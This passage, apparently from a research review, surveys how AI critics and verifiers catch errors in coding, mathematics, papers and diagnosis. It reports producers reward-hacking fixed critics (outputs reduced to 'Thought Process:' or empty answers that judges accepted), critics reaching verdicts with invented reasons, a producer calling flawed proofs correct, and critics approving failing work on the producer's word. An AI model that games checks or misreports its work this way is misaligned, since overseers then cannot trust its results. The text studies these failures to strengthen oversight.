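The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger producer, whose score on these problems rose from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. But on a second set of programming problems, one round with the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score only from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained critic raised it to 35.4%. The evidence that a weaker model can learn to guide a stronger one therefore comes mainly from the first set of problems.

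A critic rewarded only for the revision can score well without judging the original answer accurately. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such rewards on school mathematics. When the critic earned a reward for a correct final answer, it became too conservative and encouraged the producer to leave its answers alone. When correcting a wrong answer earned 1 and keeping a right one earned 0.2, the critic became too aggressive and led the producer to change more right answers to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

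Xi and colleagues train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict on the original answer. In the second, it also earns a reward for a correct revision, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. For a small Qwen model, they report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others.

Essays and research reports can't be checked by running tests, so *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score each critique. The judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the producer acts on it and whether that aspect of the text improves. A score based only on the final text would credit the critic for improvements the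 producer made without its help.

The same study found that larger untrained critics wrote critiques that looked better but hardly improved the revisions, whereas larger producers gained more from the same critique. A trained critic with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better than an untrained one with 120 billion. A critic tuned to one producer can become less effective as that producer changes, so Kim, Khalifa and colleagues also train the two in turn, first the critic, then the producer on its own improved revisions, then the critic again. This raised the producer's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7. Models did all the scoring, so some of the gain may reflect their biases.

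### Checking that the faults are real

Where experts have already marked answers as right or wrong, the simplest reward is for the correct verdict. But a critic can reach the correct verdict for an invented reason. Consider this faulty proof that if n² is even, then n is even:

1. Let n be even, so n = 2k.
2. Then n² = 4k², which is even.
3. So if n² is even, n is even.

Each calculation is right, but the proof shows the converse of the claim. An expert gives it 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three critics review it:

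| Critique | Score given | Reward for the verdict | Are the faults real? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This proves the converse." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Step 2 is wrong, because (2k)² is 2k²." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "No faults." | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the reward depends only on the verdict, the first two critiques score the same, although the second would lead the producer to change a correct step and leave the real flaw in place. A critic might not even need to read the proofs. If 80 of 100 training proofs should be scored 0 and the rest 1, rejecting every proof with a stock complaint earns 80% of the maximum reward.

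Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, solve this by training a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults that the critic names exist and justify its score. The critic's reward becomes

format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score.

The reward's terms are multiplied together, so a correct verdict with invented reasons gets no reward. Experts created the training data by scoring proofs and then the critic's analyses of them. With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from the critic learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

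Shao and colleagues then used the critic to train a producer of proofs. The producer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws, so they weighted its reward 0.76 for the proof and 0.24 for an honest self-review. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the producer correctly explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

As the producer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the critic needed new training data. The system reviewed each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no review found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university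 mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. It generated many proofs per problem and reviewed each 64 times, so the result doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

Later work rewards the content of a critique in other ways. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns a small number of human critiques into lists of key points for each answer, and a model checks whether a new critique covers them correctly. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which reviews generated images, has the critic draw a box around the fault, because a simple rule can check a location more easily than an explanation.

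Critiques with expert-marked faults are scarce. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected five sets in *FindTheFlaws*:

| Set | Material | Reliable items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical questions | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics and science theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments about whether programs are correct | 1,266 |
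| CELS | Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | 372, with 4,022 sentences marked one by one |

The sets score a critic separately for reaching the right verdict and for finding the same error as the expert. One part of Python650 contains only arguments that reach the right verdict but name the wrong error, and a reward based only on the verdict encourages such arguments. The sets are small for training a critic from scratch, but a developer could use them to check whether training has improved a critic's reasons as well as its verdicts.

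### Training a producer against a fixed critic

Using a critic's score as the producer's reward is risky if the critic never changes. Any wrong answer that the critic accepts gets as much reward as a right one, and training makes such answers more common. Kirchner and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score. The prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and its accuracy eventually fell. They stopped each round when it dropped below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the prover's solutions generally delayed the collapse in later rounds.

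*Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists more extreme cases. In one, 94% of a producer's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judging model accepted as correct. In another, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

Ordinary testing can easily miss these weaknesses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), only 19 of 174,760 answers written before training used any of 14 known types of trick, so a critic that accepted every such answer would still have looked sound on a normal sample. The study therefore measures how often a judge accepts each trick before training starts.

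Some errors in the critic do little harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a producer against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. The producer exploited checkers that were too lenient, but errors were harmless when the answers were still ranked correctly. The advantage formula may explain this. If a critic gives right answers 0.6 and wrong ones 0.2, instead of 1 and 0, a group of two right and two wrong answers still gets advantages of +1 and −1.

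A better critic reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak checker, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, with a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. The producer trained on the weak checker peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, while the one trained on the strong checker reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The panel still rejected some of the gains that the strong checker credited. Short training runs may be safer. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a fixed critic was the only source of reward for an agent doing machine-learning research, and it still gave a useful signal in runs of 40 steps.

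A developer who trains a producer this way should keep a second measure that is not used in training, such as tests or expert labels on a sample. If the critic's score keeps rising and the second measure does not, the developer should stop and retrain the critic on the producer's latest work.

The critic used for training should also not be the one that decides whether work is accepted. Trębacz and colleagues add that the two jobs need different settings, since false alarms are tolerable in training but not in reviews for people. Their reviewer and producer are the same underlying model, so they watch for signs that the producer is learning to avoid its own checks. Code was revised after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the two kinds of change may differ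 in difficulty, and when the reviewer had less time to reason, its recall fell faster on model-written code.

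## How often critics catch real errors

The clearest evidence on whether critics catch errors comes from software, where hidden tests can determine whether a finished program works. The results seem to conflict at first. Adding a critic helped almost every producer in one large comparison, but in another, critics approved about half of the failing work, and removing them raised the average score.

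### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

Zhang and colleagues, who found that separate critics did better than self-checking, compared 17 designs in four groups. Two designs add an instruction to run the finished work before stopping. Three send the producer reminders during the task. Eight interrupt the producer when it tries to finish and make it check its work or keep going. The last four send the work to a critic, and the producer revises it once based on the critic's findings. The ranges below run from the worst to the best design in each group, with each design's results averaged over seven producers. Cost is relative to having no check.

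| Group | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench, points | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76× | up to 1.56× |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

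The critics added little cost partly because they ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper per token than all but one of the producer models. A team that used its most expensive model as the critic would pay more.

The task sets are small, with 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and about 30 from SWE-bench. Each producer attempted each task three times, so one extra success raises its score by a little over a point. All seven producers worked on the same tasks, so averaging their scores doesn't remove the element of chance in which tasks were included. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks partly by how often models had solved them before, to get a mix of easy and hard ones, so the gains may be smaller on easier everyday work.

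The critics' clearest advantage was that they rarely lowered accuracy. Across four critic designs, seven producers and two benchmarks, accuracy fell in 5 of 56 comparisons. With the designs that made the producer check itself at the end, it fell in 27 of 112. On SWE-bench, two producers account for most of the critics' gain. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points and MiniMax-M2.5 gained 7 to 14, while the other five gained 0.7 to 3.0 points on average, depending on the design.

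### A bug that only appeared below zero

The critic in these experiments must list the task's requirements, weight them by importance and test each one by running the work. A requirement counts as met only if a test run by the critic shows it. The critic must also check whether it has repeated the producer's mistake and whether a wrong answer could pass the same test. A critic this strict will probably raise some false objections, but they can't block the work, because the pipeline accepts the next version without another review.

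In one case, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a COBOL program that updates account balances into Python. Its version matched the original on the valid and invalid transactions it tried, so it declared the task finished. The critic then tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. COBOL stored the number without a sign, because the field has no room for one, but the Python version wrote a minus sign and made the file one character too long. After the critic reported the mismatch, Qwen3.7-Max reproduced it, corrected the number format and passed the hidden tests. Without a critic, the same model compared the two programs, found no difference and failed.

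A critic can also find a real error too late for the producer to fix it. In another case, the critic confirmed that a program did not finish cleaning up after a user cancelled its tasks, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the producer had finished fixing the problem. A pipeline with a deadline needs time reserved for revision as well as review.

Zhang and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the designs, so the cases don't show how common such findings are. Their main results include the change in accuracy but not how many wrong answers the critics rejected, so the critics' recall is unknown. The main results also leave out how many right answers the critics objected to.

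### Showing the critic more, or adding critics

In two of the four critic designs, the critic sees only the task and the producer's changes. In the other two, it also sees the whole run, including the producer's reasoning and commands. Zhang and colleagues also tested both versions on VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as building a playable game or an animated poster. People compared the results with and without the check, not knowing which was which. The last row gives the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost.

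| | Changes only | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | +5.9 and +6.9 | +8.4 and +9.5 |
| SWE-bench | +5.1 and +6.6 | +6.1 and +3.9 |
| VisualBench | +21.2 and +23.8 | +13.2 and +21.6 |

Showing the critic the whole run helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently elsewhere, and it raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43% on the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing it only the changes by default. The whole run may help when much of the work is commands that leave few traces in the files, and may hurt when the producer's account persuades the critic, but they didn't test either explanation.

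One producer, Qwen3.8-Max, raises the VisualBench averages considerably. It had a net preference of 71 to 92 points with a critic, while the other six producers averaged between 4 and 13 points. For visual work, requiring the critic to look at the rendered result instead of only reading the code generally helped.

On Terminal-Bench, the producers in one of the designs solved 56.8% of tasks without a critic. Additional critics or rounds brought smaller gains than the first critic.

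| Review | Tasks solved | Total cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first critic added 5.9 points, and the next three together added 3.1. Critics with shared blind spots would be expected to show this pattern, and these were all copies of the same model. Going from one critic to four cost about $5 per extra task solved. Four critics were cheaper than four rounds because the producer received all their findings together and revised once. Extra rounds also had uneven effects. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

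### Critics that could only read the work

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits each task among three agents. The planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the code. The producer edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. The critic reads the full requirements, the code and the producer's test logs, then approves or fails the work, but can't run anything. Operating-system permissions enforce these limits, and a fixed script grades the result.

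In the main test of the critics, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini filled the three roles in all 27 possible combinations. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with a verdict from the critic:

| | Critic approved | Critic rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that failed the grader | 384 | 394 | 778 |
| Work that passed the grader | 285 | 20 | 305 |

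The critics caught 51% of the failing work (recall) and falsely rejected 7% of the passing work. Of the work they rejected, 95% failed the grader, so a rejection was strong evidence of failure. An approval was weak evidence of success, since only 43% of the approved work passed, compared with 28% of all the work that received a verdict. The share of failing work approved varied widely by model, from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 60% for Haiku and 77% for Gemini.

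The other 942 runs had no verdict because of technical errors, time limits or a critic that never finished. If we count all of them as failing work that the critic rejected, the share of failing work approved drops from 49% to 22%. The lower figure suits a pipeline that blocks everything without a verdict, but it counts missing verdicts as errors the critic caught. The 49% is a better measure of the critic's judgement because it covers only runs with a verdict. On tasks whose grading scripts had passed extra checks, the critic still approved 39% of failing work, so faulty grading probably doesn't explain the result.

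Kim and colleagues examined the 384 false acceptances and found that Haiku most often approved work without inspecting the producer's evidence, while Gemini most often repeated the producer's claim that the work was complete without checking the work against the requirements. The instructions required the critic to check every requirement but didn't require it to show evidence for each one.

### When removing the critic raised the score

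In a separate test on 155 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the critic raised the average score, which gives partial credit for each check passed, by 5.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most lenient critic, and other models gave different results. On 90 tasks, seven of 13 models solved more with a critic than without, five solved fewer and one solved the same number. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 33.3% of tasks without a critic to 37.8% with one, while GPT-5.4 fell from 34.4% to 27.8%.

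Two of the gains are suspiciously large. With a critic, Haiku's score rose from 1.1% to 28.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6.7% to 27.8%. As single agents, both models also scored about 20 points lower with the full requirements than with only the brief. Something other than review quality seems to affect their scores.

A critic that approves failing work leaves the score unchanged, so leniency can't explain why a critic would lower it. The harm has to come from the critic's objections, or from the time and attention that review takes. In one task based on a real bug in Django, a web development framework, the producer had written a patch that would have raised its score. The critic asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the producer overcorrected and broke an existing test.

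Kim and colleagues also compared enforced roles, where the critic could not edit the producer's code, with roles that existed only in the prompt. Critics tried to edit the code 256 times without enforcement and 72 times with it. The share of tasks solved was almost the same, at 42.7% and 40.5%, and the difference could easily be chance. Enforcement therefore made the division of work clearer but did not measurably improve the results. The version without enforcement also let the agents share their message history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing rights.

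### People in the critic's seat

The TeamBench study also included 40 sessions with 18 people. In 17 of the sessions, one person acted as the critic for an AI planner and an AI producer. The median session lasted three minutes and involved two recorded actions. The person approved the work in 16 of these sessions, but only four of the 17 results passed every check when Kim and colleagues graded them later. So at least 12 of the approved results failed at least one check.

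Teams did no better when people filled all three roles. These 11 sessions took much longer, with a median of 26 minutes, but the human critics approved all 11 results even though none passed every check. Of 32 survey responses from these teams, 17 named time pressure as a main cause of failure and only 4 named missed verification.

The strict count understates how well the people did. The later grading could not fully reproduce one of the tests, so some good work may have failed, and the results in the 17 mixed sessions met 79% of the checks on average. The sample is also small, and the people worked on different tasks from the models. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that a person approving the work would have caught what the models missed. A pipeline that asks a person to approve work should also show them the evidence for each requirement.

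### Why the two studies differ

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's access | Can run the work and its own tests | Can read the code and the producer's logs |
| Who revises | A producer that has the full task | A producer that has only a brief and messages |
| Difficulty | Producers solve 55% and 71% of tasks alone | Teams solve 11% to 27% in the role-mixing test |
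| Mandate | Test each requirement and show the result | Check each requirement by reading |
| Main measurement | Change in tasks solved | Verdicts compared with the grader |

Part of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Without a check, producers failed about 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. If the critic rejected only half of those failures, as in TeamBench, and the producer repaired 42% of the rejected work without damaging anything, accuracy would rise by 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.42, or about 9.5 points. That equals the best result Zhang and colleagues report. A critic that misses half of all errors can therefore still be well worth using if the producer can fix the ones it catches.

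The rest is conjecture, because neither study changed these conditions one at a time. The critics plausibly succeeded because they could run the program, since the COBOL bug became visible only when the critic ran both versions. But running the program isn't enough on its own. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study could also run tests and still did barely better than chance, though probably on harder cases.

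The producer's ability to act on a finding may matter as much. In TeamBench, only about a quarter of the key terms from the requirements appeared in the producer's commands and their output. A producer that was never given a requirement can easily misread an objection about it, and this may happen in any pipeline where the critic has more information about the task than the producer. A simple precaution is to quote the relevant requirement in the finding.

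On harder tasks, the critic probably has more failures to catch, but the producer is less able to repair them. TeamBench's teams beat a single agent by 15.7 points on the 20% of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and trailed it by 7 to 10 points on the 60% where it scored highest. The teams also included a planner, so this comparison doesn't measure the critic's effect alone. Some of the pattern would also arise by chance, because sorting tasks by the single agent's score puts its unlucky runs in the lowest group and its lucky ones in the highest.

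### How well coding agents check themselves

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured detection and repair separately for agents that check their own work. Ten models attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks three times. The analysis had three steps:

1. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the first point at which the agent had a complete solution. They also recorded whether the agent's next checks exposed an error.
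2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader, to learn whether the first solution was right.
3. They compared that result with the agent's own checks and with the final outcome.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs with a complete solution, although their instructions didn't tell them to. Their checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then repaired 49% of those. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, and 90% of correct solutions passed.

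| | First solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of ten models | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their own errors but repaired more of what they detected. Their lower detection rate fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that critics reject fewer of a strong producer's mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, could often detect that its program had crashed but couldn't fix it. A better critic would probably help such a producer little, but it could help GPT-5.5, which misses half of its errors and repairs three quarters of those it finds.

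Only 52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own checks were right. Although 90% of right solutions passed and 61% of wrong ones didn't, about two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. Of 100 solutions, about 32 are right and 68 are wrong. About 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones pass, so just over half of the 55 that pass are right.

The 61% covers only the first round of checks, and later rounds could catch more. An error also counts as detected if a command's output showed it, even if the agent did not notice at first. On 20 runs that people had checked, each annotating model's labels were fully right 77% to 87% of the time. The agents were also checking their own work, so the figures don't measure how well a separate critic would have done on the same solutions.

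These self-checks worked much better than asking a model to reread an answer, probably because the agents ran commands. Average accuracy rose by 25 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Finding and fixing errors in the first round accounts for roughly 21 of those points, so later work must have fixed some errors that the first checks missed.

Luo and colleagues then trained three Qwen models to check their own work better. Each model wrote a first solution, and a stronger model took over to check and repair it. Training used only the stronger model's part of the successful runs. This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which was 4 to 9 points more than the gain from training on runs the stronger model had produced from start to finish. A likely reason is that the training data included corrections of the kinds of mistakes the trained models make.

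### What a low complaint rate leaves out

Companies that use critics on their own code usually publish different figures. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool the company runs on nearly every proposed change to its own software. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then the tool tries to filter out false alarms and ranks the remaining findings by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

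Before the company introduced the tool, 16% of proposed changes received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The tool reports findings on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and on 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

The last figure leaves out every bug that the tool missed, so it isn't a full error rate. Suppose a set of changes contains 200 bugs, and one critic correctly reports 20 of them while another correctly reports 190, with no false findings from either. Engineers would mark none of the findings as incorrect for either critic, but the first has a recall of 10% and the second 95%. A critic could improve the figure by reporting only the most obvious bugs.

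The figure is also a weak measure of false alarms. Anthropic's documentation describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each comment, but an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without pressing either. If, hypothetically, engineers rated 50 of 1,000 findings and marked 8 as wrong, the published rate would be 0.8%, although 16% of the rated findings were wrong. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings get a rating.

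The rise from 16% to 54% reflects more comments, not necessarily more bugs caught. It shows that many changes now get closer attention, which may be the main benefit when engineers are producing far more code than before. Individual catches can also be important. The tool once flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer who wrote it said they would not have noticed. But the published figures don't measure how many such bugs still get through.

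### Verifiers in mathematical agents

Research mathematics has no grading script, so the evidence there comes from experts who read the finished proofs. In Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, one part proposes a solution and a critic, called the verifier, looks for flaws in it (Google DeepMind, 2026). The verifier can accept the solution, send it to a reviser for minor fixes or send the agent back to try again. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saved time for the mathematicians who worked with it.

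*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in the first round of FirstProof. That result is for the whole system and includes no comparison with the same model without a verifier. The developers are fairly cautious about the verifier in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). InfoQ (2026) quotes them as saying that Aletheia is still more prone to errors than human experts even with the verifier, and that it tends to misinterpret ambiguous questions. ProofCouncil also misinterpreted ambiguous questions.

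In a small test, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gave a step-by-step critic two of Aletheia's proofs for the same FirstProof problem, one valid and one invalid. The critic struggled with the hidden error in the invalid proof and did not validate the valid one in any of three runs. Mathematicians in that field take for granted that semisimple Lie groups are linear. The valid proof relied on this convention without stating it, and the critic repeatedly got stuck on the unstated assumption.

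The critic did better once it received the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution. It first marked a step as flawed because the step differed from the published literature, then withdrew the objection after working out that the difference was harmless. The test covered only two proofs, too few to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that a critic's mandate for specialised work should list the field's unstated conventions.

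In the second round of FirstProof, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on public models, including ProofCouncil. At least two expert referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Two more received a solution that might work after major repairs, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

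The referees noticed that the faulty solutions often set out the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. Some appealed to "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited papers that did not contain the result. A critic that checks every line equally will spend most of its effort on the parts least likely to be wrong. Its mandate could be to start with the step the solution most depends on and to treat any appeal to standard arguments as a claim that needs a proof or a source.

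The academic systems included citation checks, but these also failed. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author so closely that they reused its terms and labels, but they never cited it. A check that opens each listed source can't find this fault, because the missing source isn't listed. The critic would have to search for earlier work and compare it with the text.

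Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that academic teams can build systems that do better mathematics than the underlying models, but at a substantial cost. The test compares complete systems, which differ in much more than their critics. It also uses problems that several leading models had failed to solve in earlier trials, so the results describe work near the limit of what the systems could do.

### Errors in published papers

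Published papers allow a more direct test of recall, because some contain errors that their authors later acknowledged. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SPOT, by Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), which contains 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the faults it reported were among the 91. Models also rarely found the same errors again when they repeated the review.

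That 6.1% is a lower limit on the share of reported faults that were real, because a paper can contain errors that nobody has corrected. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas or tables that didn't match the text. Experts then judged 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. The newer model and the narrower kind of error must explain some of the difference from SPOT, but the scoring also contributes, because experts could credit mistakes that nobody had listed beforehand.

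FLAWS, another benchmark from 2025, uses planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims. GPT-5 located 39.1% of them when it could point to ten places in each paper. The models in all three studies are well behind current ones, so these rates shouldn't guide a choice of critic today. But the contrast between them shows that a critic can be right about most of what it reports and still miss most of the errors that matter.

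### The devil's advocate in a diagnostic panel

In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a prominent medical system, one language model plays a panel of five doctors who work through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. One doctor keeps the list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one watches costs and one checks the quality of the panel's output. The fifth, Dr. Challenger, acts as devil's advocate by looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposing tests that could rule it out.

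Microsoft's 2025 preprint on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. With o3 as the underlying model, the panel correctly diagnosed about 80% of cases, against about 79% for o3 alone, and spent roughly 70% less on tests. A more expensive version that combined several panels reached 85.5% accuracy.

None of the variants in the preprint removes Dr. Challenger, the devil's advocate, and keeps the other four doctors. They change the budget, the questions and tests allowed, or the number of panels. The saving on tests could come mainly from the doctor who watches costs, and the higher accuracy from combining panels. The preprint is therefore evidence for the panel as a whole, and a developer can't use it to estimate what a devil's advocate would add. Measuring that would only require running the same cases without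 that role.

### The studies side by side

The table lists these results alongside a few from elsewhere in the literature. In the false-alarm column, some studies give the share of correct work that the critic rejected, and others give the share of the critic's findings that were wrong. These two measures are not comparable. The net effects also have different starting points.

| Study | Critic | Type of error | Recall | False alarms | Net effect |
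|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Separate model that runs the work | Failed coding tasks | Not measured | Not measured | +5.9 to +9.5 points on Terminal-Bench, +3.9 to +6.6 on SWE-bench |
| Kim and colleagues, models | Separate model that only reads | Unmet software requirements | 51% | 7% of passing work | −5.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash, mixed for other models |
| Kim and colleagues, people | Person reviewing two agents | Unmet software requirements | At most 1 of 13 | None or 1 of 4 | Not measured |
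| Luo and colleagues | The producer's own checks | Wrong first solutions | 61% | At most 10% of right solutions | +25 points by the end of the run |
| Anthropic | Several agents and a filter | Bugs in proposed changes | Not reported | Under 1% of findings marked incorrect | Substantive comments on 54% of changes, up from 16% |
| Qiu and Gill | Critic and checker | Failed programming tasks | Not measured | Not measured | +10 points over the producer alone |
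| McAleese and colleagues | CriticGPT | Bugs inserted in code | Higher than paid reviewers | More invented bugs than people working with it | More thorough human reviews |
| Tanveer | Model from another family | Wrong olympiad answers | 56% | 2% of right answers | +12 points |
| Tanveer | Second copy of the producer | Wrong olympiad answers | 85% | 35% of right answers | +6 points |
| Google DeepMind | Aletheia's verifier | Flaws in research proofs | Not reported | Not reported | Not isolated |
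| Abouzaid and colleagues | Checks inside three academic systems | Flaws in research proofs | Not measured | Not measured | Some gains over the base models, not isolated |
| SPOT | o3 | Errors behind corrections and retractions | 21% | Up to 94% of findings | No revision |
| MAI-DxO | Devil's advocate on a panel | Wrong diagnoses | Not measured | Not measured | Not isolated |

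## Testing a critic and finding its blind spots

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it evaluates, so a team has to test its critic on answers from its own producer.

### The test procedure

1. Collect past answers that the team already knows to be right or wrong.
2. Plant faults of every kind that the mandate names.
3. Add clean answers as controls.
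4. Run the critic on live work without letting it block anything.
5. Have people audit a random sample of the answers it accepts.
6. Show the producer the findings, and log its uptake and the result of each rejection (repair, damage, miscorrection or no change).

Bugs and reports that were later corrected make good test cases, because the correction shows where the fault was. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) built its test set from real security flaws and kept the description and patch for each. A model compared the auditor's findings with this evidence, and people rechecked every match so that lenient matching couldn't inflate recall. The critic must not be able to look up the correction. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, switched off web search when they tested their AI reviewer on withdrawn papers, because it might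 have found the reasons for withdrawal online.

The recorded verdicts can also be wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review chip-design code, using pairs of one correct and one buggy module for the same specification. Six of the first 120 modules labeled buggy had correct logic and had failed their tests only because of simulation quirks. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the models had supposedly missed. A person should look at each apparent miss before the team blames the critic.

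The scoring software also needs testing, and a simple test is to run it on dummy critics that accept everything, reject everything or have the answer key. In *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures, the first scorer gave every method zero for locating the fault. *CatchBench* found the bug because a control with the right answers also scored zero.

### Planting faults and adding controls

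For the three charges in the mandate, the planted faults could look like this:

| Kind of fault | How to plant it | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Delete the answer's mention of a result that weakens its conclusion | The critic cites that result from the record |
| Unsupported leap | Strengthen a conclusion beyond its evidence, for example from "some" to "all" | The critic names the missing premise |
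| Better explanation | Remove the comparison that ruled out a rival explanation | The critic names the rival and an observation that would decide between the two |

A rejection for the wrong reason shouldn't count as a catch. In Mahmud's tests, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but explained the bug correctly in only 41%. The problem was smaller for the stronger models, and 94% of all correct rejections named the real defect.

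Each faulty answer should have a clean copy. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* includes 637 such pairs and scores a checker by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate on the clean copies, so a checker that rejects everything scores zero. If the critic raises the same objection to both copies, the objection can't be about the planted fault, so it is either a false alarm or a real fault that nobody planted. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that look for defects in apps, tells the two apart by replaying a sample of unmatched reports on the clean and faulty versions and inspecting the source code.

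Some test answers should contain several faults, because models may stop after finding the first few. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one, 55% in files that had three and 44% in files that had five. That model is old, but the effect is easy to test for. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses versions of the same case with zero, one and two defects, and its prompt allows for any of these numbers.

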